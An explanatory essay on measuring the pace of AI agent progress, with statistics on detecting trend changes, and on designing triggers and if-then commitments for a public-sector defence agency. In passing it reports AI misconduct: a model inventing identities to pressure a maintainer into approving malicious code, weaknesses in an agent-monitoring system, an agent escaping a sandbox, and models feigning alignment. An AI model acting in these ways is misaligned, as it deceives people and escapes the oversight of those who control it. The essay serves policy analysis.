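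The withheld tasks make the measured gain too small. Suppose AI saves 10% of the time on half of a developer's tasks and 60% on the other half, for an average of 35%. If the developer withholds half of the tasks with the larger saving, the measured average is 27%. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant in the original study says he withheld tasks that seemed too important or daunting to do without AI, and large, open-ended ones that were hard to describe. METR (2026) therefore treats its newer estimate as a probable lower bound.

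As AI becomes more useful, fewer people will agree to work without it, so the trial will lose the cases that matter most. METR is trying other methods, including automatic analysis of the records that coding agents leave. A trial could also compare this year's agents with last year's. Volunteers would give up less, and the trial would measure recent progress directly.

### Cost, revenue and incidents

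The price of a task determines who can afford to use an ability. According to the news site The Decoder, the best model on a benchmark of 91 knowledge-work tasks, Claude Fable 5, cost over $31 per task and fully solved 3% of them, while the cheapest model cost about four cents per task. That is roughly $1,000 for each task Fable 5 fully solved. A planner should watch this cost per success, because even a cheap attempt takes up somebody's time when it fails. For the defence agency, this means the cost of one successful intrusion. A sharp fall in that cost would bring in attackers who could not previously afford the best agents, even if those agents did not improve.

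Revenue is hard to fake because it reflects what customers will pay for, but the industry's total can appear to accelerate even when no single company is growing faster than before. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the leading AI companies' combined revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Over that time, OpenAI grew three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold. The combined growth rate rose because Anthropic made up an increasing share of the total.

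The agency should track each company separately, because combined earnings can grow faster each year even when no company's growth rate has risen. Suppose one company earns 100 and grows 3.5-fold a year, and another earns 10 and grows tenfold. Their total goes from 110 to 450, then to 2,225 and then to about 14,300, so it grows 4.1-fold, 4.9-fold and 6.4-fold.

Incidents can prove that a danger exists, but their number is a poor measure of how fast agents are becoming more capable. The count also depends on how many people use agents, which grows each month, on what companies choose to disclose, and on how many incidents are noticed. Bot Mutiny lists an incident from a test by the UK AI Security Institute, in which Claude Mythos 5 invented identities to press the maintainer of a real software project into approving malicious code. It also reports that METR and Redwood Research found weaknesses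 in the system OpenAI used to monitor its internal agents. Better monitoring would raise the count even if agents behaved no worse. The most difficult thing an agent has done in an incident is more useful to track than the total number of incidents.

### Telling a change from noise

A single new model can seem to break a trend. The newsletter Understanding AI noted that METR's estimate of a 12-hour time horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 was twice its estimate for GPT-5.2, released only two months earlier. With a four-month doubling time, the horizon should have grown by a factor of 1.4 in two months. The excess is half a doubling, well within METR's margin of error for Claude Opus 4.6.

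How many models would settle the matter? On a logarithmic scale, the growth rate is the slope of a line, in doublings per month. The standard error of a slope fitted to several models is

SE = σ / √( Σ (tᵢ − t̄)² )

Here tᵢ is the release date of each model in months, t̄ is the average date, and σ is the typical error in one horizon estimate, measured in doublings. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.5 on its revised suite implies a σ of about half a doubling. For five models released two months apart, the squared distances from the average date add up to 40, so the standard error is 0.5 / √40, or about 0.08 doublings per month.

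Suppose the doubling time was four months, a slope of 0.25 doublings per month, and a record-setting model appears every two months. The analyst announces a change only if an unchanged trend would produce a slope at least as steep as the observed one less than 5% of the time. The table shows how many new models are needed for about an 80% chance of detecting a real change, and how many months that takes.

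| New doubling time | Only the growth rate can have changed | A one-off jump is also possible |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 3 models (6 months) | 5 models (10 months) |
| 3 months | 5 models (10 months) | 9 models (18 months) |
| 3.5 months | 10 models (20 months) | 16 models (32 months) |

The smaller numbers hold only if the analyst knows exactly what the old trend was and when it changed. If a jump is possible, as dprkay suggests for the Mythos models, the analyst has to estimate the new slope from the new models alone, which takes longer.

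Both versions are optimistic in other ways. An analyst who picks the date of the change after seeing the data will raise false alarms more than 5% of the time. Errors also grow as a test saturates. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 implies a σ of 0.9 doublings, and with that σ, detecting a change to a two-month doubling time would take seven models instead of five. Tests with many more long tasks would help more than waiting, because halving σ reduces the standard error as much as quadrupling the sum under the root.

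Similar delays have occurred before. In March 2025, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* could report only that the trend might have accelerated in 2024. METR's revised task suite gave clearer evidence ten months later.

### False alarms and misses

Planners should decide how much evidence to require based on how much harm each possible mistake would do. They don't have to wait for 5% significance, a convention that suits scientists because they can usually wait.

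Suppose three new models have come out since a possible change, a one-off jump is possible, and the agency thinks there is a 20% chance that the growth rate has doubled. With the strict rule, the agency raises a false alarm 5% of the time when nothing has changed, and catches 41% of real changes. With a looser rule, it raises a false alarm 20% of the time when nothing has changed, and catches 72% of real changes. The table compares the expected losses, counting a false alarm as one unit.

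| Cost of a miss | Strict rule | Loose rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| 9 units | 1.10 | 0.67 |

If a false alarm means a few weeks of extra checks and a miss means that intruders reach the hospitals, the loose rule is clearly better. The strict rule may be better if the response to an alarm is to shut down public services. Repeated false alarms also lead officials to stop responding to alarms, which the table doesn't account for.

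Adding indicators helps only when their errors are independent. AECI and Epoch's index share a method and many benchmarks, so a rise in both is barely more convincing than a rise in one. It would be much more convincing if successful intrusions became cheaper and progress on a fixed sample of real work also sped up.

### Late readings

Even a clear indicator lags behind the technology if it is built from public models, because companies use their best models internally before releasing them. Mowshowitz reports that adding Anthropic's recent internal releases raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9.

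Official wording can hide a change too. In its public August report, Anthropic stated that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic put the central estimate just below two in the private version and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators. A reader of the public version could easily have assumed a much lower figure.

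This mattered because one of Anthropic's own safety thresholds was a doubling of the pace that was plausibly caused by AI. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. METR published that finding on 5 November, 113 days after the July date. Cotra notes that Anthropic told investors the same week that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. She concluded from METR's report that it already had.

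Time horizons were doubling about every 110 days, so an agency that learned in November what AI agents could do in July was a full doubling behind before it began to respond.

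## Linking indicators to actions prepared in advance

An agency that learns of new abilities months late can recover some of that time by deciding beforehand how it will respond. It chooses a trigger, the value of an indicator at which the planned action begins, and prepares as much as it can before the indicator reaches that value. AI companies and water engineers have each developed a method for this.

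### If-then commitments

Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the AI companies' method in 2023, described it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). A developer promises to have certain safeguards in place if a model has a certain capability, and to delay the model if the safeguards are not ready. A regulator could impose the same rule by law.

Karnofsky's main example of a tripwire is a model's ability to guide a malicious novice through making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction, with a substantial chance of success. Once a model has this ability, the developer may offer the model only in settings where a determined person would reliably fail to get such advice. The developer must also guard the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because anyone who steals them can remove the model's training to refuse. A developer that can't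 do both should not release or even store the model.

Such a commitment appeals to planners because people can accept it without agreeing on a forecast. Those who expect the capability soon also expect the safeguards soon, while those who think it is decades away expect to need little more than testing. They still have to agree on which capability is dangerous and which safeguards are enough, and they can easily carry their disagreement about timing into those questions.

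Testing for the tripwire is difficult because the ideal experiment, giving novices a laboratory and the model to see whether they could make a weapon, can't be done safely. A technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a substitute in which novices simulate the main steps, some with the model's help and some without. Most tests in 2024 were much cheaper, such as sets of biology questions, and easier than the real task. A model that fails an easy test is probably not dangerous, but one that passes may or may not be. Karnofsky therefore suggests a buffer, making the safeguards compulsory when tests show that the tripwire is near.

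### Adaptive pathways in water management

An if-then commitment usually links one threshold to one response. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) describes how to plan whole sequences of responses, using water management in the Rhine delta in the Netherlands as its case. Dykes and pumping stations are expensive and last for decades, and nobody knows how fast the sea will rise or what people will want from the land over that time. Planners therefore commit to a few actions now and work out in advance what could follow them.

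Every action has an adaptation tipping point, the conditions under which it stops meeting its objective. Suppose a town's dyke is high enough until the sea has risen by 50 centimetres. If the sea rises one centimetre a year, the dyke lasts 50 years, and at half a centimetre a year it lasts 100. The planners can be fairly sure of the 50-centimetre limit while having little idea when the sea will reach it.

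Planners then ask which actions could take over at that point. The town might build a storm barrier or move its lowest houses. Planners draw the possible sequences like a metro map, where each action is a line that ends at its tipping point and interchanges show where the town can switch to another action. The map shows which early choices rule out later ones. For example, if the town allows new housing on the only suitable site for the barrier, it can no longer build the barrier. *Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways (DAPP)* (Haasnoot, Warren and Kwakkel, 2019) adds opportunity tipping points, which might include the year when an old bridge needs replacing anyway and a barrier could be built into the new one.

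The town monitors a signpost, here the sea level, and acts when it reaches the trigger. The trigger has to come before the tipping point because building takes time. For a barrier that takes 15 years to build, the town must start at 35 centimetres if the sea is rising by one centimetre a year, and at about 42 centimetres if it is rising half as fast.

The method has spread from research into practice, including in the Dutch government's Delta Programme and flood planning in New Zealand. It is harder to apply to AI because agents' time horizons double within months, whereas the sea rises over decades. Tests also become less informative as agents improve, while a tide gauge works as well at high levels as at low ones, and the companies being monitored can influence the results.

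### Calculating the trigger

Suppose the agency that defends public computer systems judges that AI agents will seriously threaten hospital networks once their time horizon reaches 160 hours, or four working weeks. Protecting the hospitals takes nine months from the decision to act until the protection works. Test results arrive two months after agents reach the level reported. The hospitals are therefore protected eleven months after agents reach the trigger level.

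If the horizon doubles every D months, it grows by a factor of 2^(11/D) in that time, and it must not exceed 160 hours at the end. In general,

trigger = danger level / 2^((lead time + measurement delay) / doubling time)

If the doubling time is seven months, the growth factor is 2.97 and the trigger is 54 hours. At 4.3 months, the factor is 5.9 and the trigger is 27 hours. At 3.6 months, the factor is 8.3 and the trigger is 19 hours. Faster progress requires a lower trigger, so the agency still needs to estimate a range for the pace of progress, but it no longer needs to predict a date.

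By November 2026, the best agents had reached a horizon of about 40 hours, or one working week. Given the numbers above, the agency should already have started if either of the faster trends holds. If it starts only when it sees the 40-hour result, then by the time the hospitals are safe the horizon will be about 119 hours on the seven-month trend, 236 hours on the 4.3-month trend and 333 hours on the 3.6-month trend.

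The next table shows what happens when the agency sets its trigger for one doubling time and gets another.

| Trigger | Horizon doubles every 7 months | Every 4.3 months | Every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 54 hours | On time | 4.2 months late | 5.3 months late |
| 27 hours | 6.9 months early | On time | 1.8 months late |
| 19 hours | 10.4 months early | 2.1 months early | On time |

If the three doubling times are equally likely, the best trigger depends on how much harm a month of lateness does compared with a month of protection that isn't needed yet. The 19-hour trigger has the lowest expected harm if lateness does more than about three times as much harm, and the 27-hour trigger does if the ratio is between about one and three. For hospitals, where patients could die, the ratio is probably well above three.

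Shortening the lead time makes the triggers depend less on the pace. If the agency signs contracts and trains staff in advance, so that only three months of work remain, the triggers rise to 97, 71 and 61 hours. The highest is then 1.6 times the lowest, compared with 2.8 times before. For an agency that can't choose between forecasts, this advance work may be a better use of money than more forecasting.

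The formula makes no allowance for error in its inputs. If a single estimate of the horizon is typically wrong by half a doubling, and the agency wants only a 5% chance of missing the trigger because of a low reading, it has to divide the trigger by about 1.8, which lowers it from 19 hours to 11. The trigger also falls if doubling times are shrinking. If the next doubling takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last, the trigger is about 15 hours instead of 19. The danger level may be the least certain input, because nobody has measured how long a task an agent must be able to complete before it can bring down a hospital. If the true figure is 80 hours, every trigger has to be halved.

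### Capability thresholds at AI companies

The leading AI companies define their thresholds by describing what a model can do, and have few formulas like this one. In 2024, OpenAI's framework rated each model low, medium, high or critical in four areas of risk. With safeguards in place, a model had to be rated medium or below to be released, and high or below to be developed further. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set AI Safety Levels, modelled on the levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs, and each higher level required stronger security and protection against misuse. Google DeepMind listed "critical capability levels" but, as the Carnegie Endowment primer notes, decided case by case which safeguards each one required. All three companies provided for a pause if safeguards were not ready.

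The companies have since rewritten these documents several times and made some parts stricter. In February 2025, Google DeepMind matched recommended security levels to its thresholds. That September, it added a threshold for models that could manipulate people on a large scale and extended its safety reviews to large internal deployments of models that could speed up AI research.

Other revisions made the commitments easier to keep. OpenAI's April 2025 version kept only the high and critical ratings. A high rating required safeguards before release, and a critical rating also required them during development. OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, as long as OpenAI announced the change and judged that overall risk would not rise much. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to hold back a model unless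 it could guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. The new version called for a delay if Anthropic believed both that it was leading in AI development and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. In return, the company promised to publish regular risk reports and have outsiders review some of them.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, argued at the time that stopping would help nobody while competitors pressed ahead. This is a serious argument, because a cautious company that falls behind loses influence over how others behave. But it applied equally when Anthropic made the original promise, and a commitment that lapses whenever rivals are close gives little protection when companies are most tempted to take risks.

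### When nobody can rule out the danger

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under its third safety level, which it used for the first time. For every earlier model, the company had ruled out substantial help to someone trying to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Claude Opus 4 showed enough improvement in tests that Anthropic could no longer rule this out. The company had not established that the model could give such help, but it treated the threshold as crossed as a precaution. It added filters aimed at weapons-related requests and tightened security around the weights. Two months later, OpenAI took the same precaution with ChatGPT Agent, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

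Both decisions follow from how the tests work. Once a model passes the easy tests, only slow and expensive trials with human participants can settle whether it is dangerous, and a company that waits for the results before acting leaves the public exposed. Treating doubt as if the model had crossed the threshold puts the burden of proof on the company that wants to proceed, and gives it a reason to pay for better tests.

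Anthropic could take this precaution because it had prepared it in advance. By 2024, it was already saying its security and misuse teams had to hire heavily to be ready for this level. But about a week before the release, it narrowed the security standard so that the company no longer had to protect the weights from some employees who already had access to the systems that processed them. That protection may have been unrealistic from the start, but a company that changes a requirement days before it applies can't easily show outsiders that it did so on the merits.

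Uncertain estimates are harder to act on when the planned response is to halt research. In August 2026, for instance, Anthropic's central estimate of its research speed-up was only just under its own threshold. Adding filters to a chatbot inconveniences a few biologists, but halting research loses a company its competitive position, so managers have a much stronger motive to interpret an uncertain estimate as just under the threshold.

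### A limit based on perplexity

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed tying limits to a measured quantity instead of a description. Pachocki (2026) suggested perplexity in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, based a policy on it in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*.

Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text. The model reads text in pieces called tokens and gives a probability to each possible next token. If it gave probabilities p₁ to p_N to the N tokens that actually came next, then

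loss = −(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ  and  perplexity = e^loss

If a model gives the next two tokens probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, its perplexity is 4, meaning that on average it is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better, and a perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1. Developers measure the loss after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text, and before reinforcement learning.

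The measure has two advantages as a trigger. First, it does not rely on test questions that models can exhaust, and *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that it has held up while many benchmarks became obsolete. Second, it is available early. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) says that researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, which would give a regulator more of the lead time it needs.

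OpenAI published the losses of 13 of its models on a fixed sample of its own code. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. The change could partly be an artefact. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that Toby Ord raised this possibility and that OpenAI admits the sample is small. Mowshowitz doubts that an artefact explains the shape of the curve.

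Altman and Brockman propose that companies agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, and loosen them as safety methods and human abilities improve. To pass each threshold, a company would have to show that its safeguards are sufficient. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), Altman and Brockman want the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, but they don't say where it should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. *People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026) called the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is too harsh on a first proposal that came with data, but without the missing details the proposal is not yet an if-then commitment.

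### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan answered on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's loss curve and describing three drawbacks of using loss as a limit. The most basic is that loss does not account for reinforcement learning. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives the figures Kaplan used, with capability scores from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
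|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

A loss limit between 0.88 and 0.90 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. At Anthropic, three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's pretraining loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. A trigger based on loss would have missed the arrival of reasoning models.

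Kaplan also objects that companies could game the measure. Under a limit on loss, a company gains by making its model look weaker, the opposite of its incentive on a benchmark. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports his argument that changes to the training method could worsen the loss without weakening the model, so a company could evade the limit while giving up almost nothing. For instance, it might leave the kind of text used in the measurement out of pretraining and teach the same skills later, which an inspector who saw only the loss could not detect.

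The remaining drawback is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to give models aims their developers did not intend. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and some evidence that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents. Kaplan and OpenAI both have an interest in the choice of limit, since each company would prefer one that restricts its rivals first. But his figures come largely from OpenAI's disclosures, and anyone can use them to check his argument.

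A limit on loss could at most roughly halve the speed of progress, if the leading companies' models behave like the open-weight reasoning models Ivanov studied in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*. Among models with the same perplexity, capability scores rose 52% as fast as they did among the best open models overall (95% interval 35% to 75%). The slowdown could be smaller, because companies barred from better pretraining would probably put more effort into everything else. Halving the speed would still help the agency a great deal. If growth in time horizons slowed in proportion, the doubling time would rise from 3.6 months to about seven, and the agency's trigger would rise from 19 hours to about 53.

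The two companies disagree less than the exchange suggests, because Pachocki had proposed limits based on loss and other measurements. Kaplan supports sharing loss data and wants three more measures alongside it: capability after all training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. The last two are closer to the danger but much harder to measure. Perplexity is easier to measure but further from the danger, and nobody knows what level of it should trigger action. As the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky observed of OpenAI's chart, nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss.

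### Thresholds that move

Thresholds sometimes need revision. Those written in 2023 and 2024 were first attempts, and a company that learns a test was badly designed should replace it. But managers have the strongest reason to find fault with a threshold just as a valuable model approaches it.

*Retroactive if-then commitments*, a forum post, proposes that people imagine what commitments they would have written in 2020 and act on them. The author thinks a commitment from that year might have required a pause once AI showed what looked like deceptive or misaligned behaviour, or pretended to be aligned. Models have since done or nearly done all of these things, so the author wants companies to pause. The exercise is useful for checking how far standards have drifted, but it is a weak argument for any particular action, because someone who already knows what happened can choose conditions that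 have been met. The condition "what looks like" deception is also vague, and could cover anything from a false excuse to a plot.

A company can make its revisions more credible by requiring a delay, for example by letting a weaker threshold take effect only six months after publication and never for a model already in training. It could also require outsiders to approve the change. Mink reports in *OpenAI’s chief scientist calls for an AI slowdown* that in September 2026 Pachocki himself called for voluntary commitments to become mandatory standards, enforced by auditors, governments or international bodies. A company cannot repeal a law just before a launch, though law has its own delays, as the European compute threshold shows.

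OpenAI says it stopped training and testing its most capable models in September after an agent escaped from a sandbox, and Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by six weeks in late November. These decisions show that a leading company can stop for a while and survive. But each company chose when to pause and for how long, and a trigger agreed in advance is meant to limit that discretion.

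### Indicators that stop working

A trigger is useless if its indicator can't reach it. Understanding AI explains that a model can't score much above 93% on MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions, without cheating, because about 6.5% of the questions have errors. A government that had planned to act at 95% would still not have acted, even though scores rose from 43.9% for GPT-3 in 2020 to 90.2% for GPT-4.1 in 2025. Companies then stopped reporting MMLU scores.

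The agency's own triggers would have had a similar problem in 2026. All three were above 16 hours, the limit of METR's reliable measurements until new tasks arrived in November. On the 3.6-month trend, agents would have passed 19 hours in about June. The agency therefore needs to write a rule, while the indicator still works, for what to do when it can't get a reliable reading. It could name a replacement test, or extend the last reliable trend and act on the estimate.

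Training compute is also becoming less useful as an indicator. Faisal reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10²⁶ FLOP in training, far less than outsiders had assumed. The proposal to raise the European threshold to 10²⁶ would have exempted all the models below that level, unless the Commission designated them individually.

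Using several indicators protects against the failure of any one of them, but the agency has to decide how to combine them. Suppose three independent indicators each miss a real danger 30% of the time and raise a false alarm 10% of the time.

| Rule | Misses a real danger | Raises a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Act on one chosen indicator | 30% | 10% |
| Act if any of the three crosses | 3% | 27% |
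| Act if at least two cross | 22% | 3% |
| Act only if all three cross | 66% | 0.1% |

Requiring two of three indicators to cross their thresholds produces fewer false alarms and misses fewer real dangers than relying on a single indicator. Requiring all three misses most real dangers and lets a company block the response by gaming one measure. The agency can also use different rules for different actions, starting cheap preparations when any one indicator crosses its threshold but taking services offline only when two do. Real indicators are rarely independent, so the benefits of combining them will be smaller than if they were.

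### Outside review and rehearsal

Outsiders can judge a company's thresholds only if they know how it tests for them. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to assess risks before and during training and to be open about how they did it, unless this would increase risk or disproportionately reveal sensitive commercial information. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (2025) proposes that companies report which internal teams and outside bodies run the tests, and what resources and how many weeks or months they have. These details would reveal a common weakness, since a tester with one week and a restricted version of the model is likely to underestimate its capabilities.

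Kaplan goes further and proposes auditors who work inside the companies and can check models that outsiders never see. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic were a trial of something similar, and they showed that such auditors need a right to publish their findings and access that doesn't depend on the company's goodwill. The auditors also need to report quickly. If the agency had to wait 113 days for a reading, as the public did for METR's finding on Anthropic's July models, it would have to lower its trigger on the fastest trend from 19 hours to 14.

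An untested lead time can do more damage than a slow audit. The agency's nine-month lead time is an estimate by people who have never protected every hospital at once. If the work takes 15 months, because suppliers are busy or hospitals can't take their systems offline in winter, then on the fastest trend the trigger should have been six hours, which agents passed around the end of 2025.

The agency can find this out cheaply by holding a rehearsal. On an ordinary workday, it announces an imaginary reading of 20 hours and records how long it takes to confirm the number, get the minister's signature, release the money and secure one hospital. It may discover that nobody has authority to sign during an election, or that the contract names a supplier that no longer exists. The agency then replaces the guesses in the formula with the measured times and recalculates its trigger. AI companies could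 run a similar test by stopping a real training run for two days and checking whether anyone kept it going.
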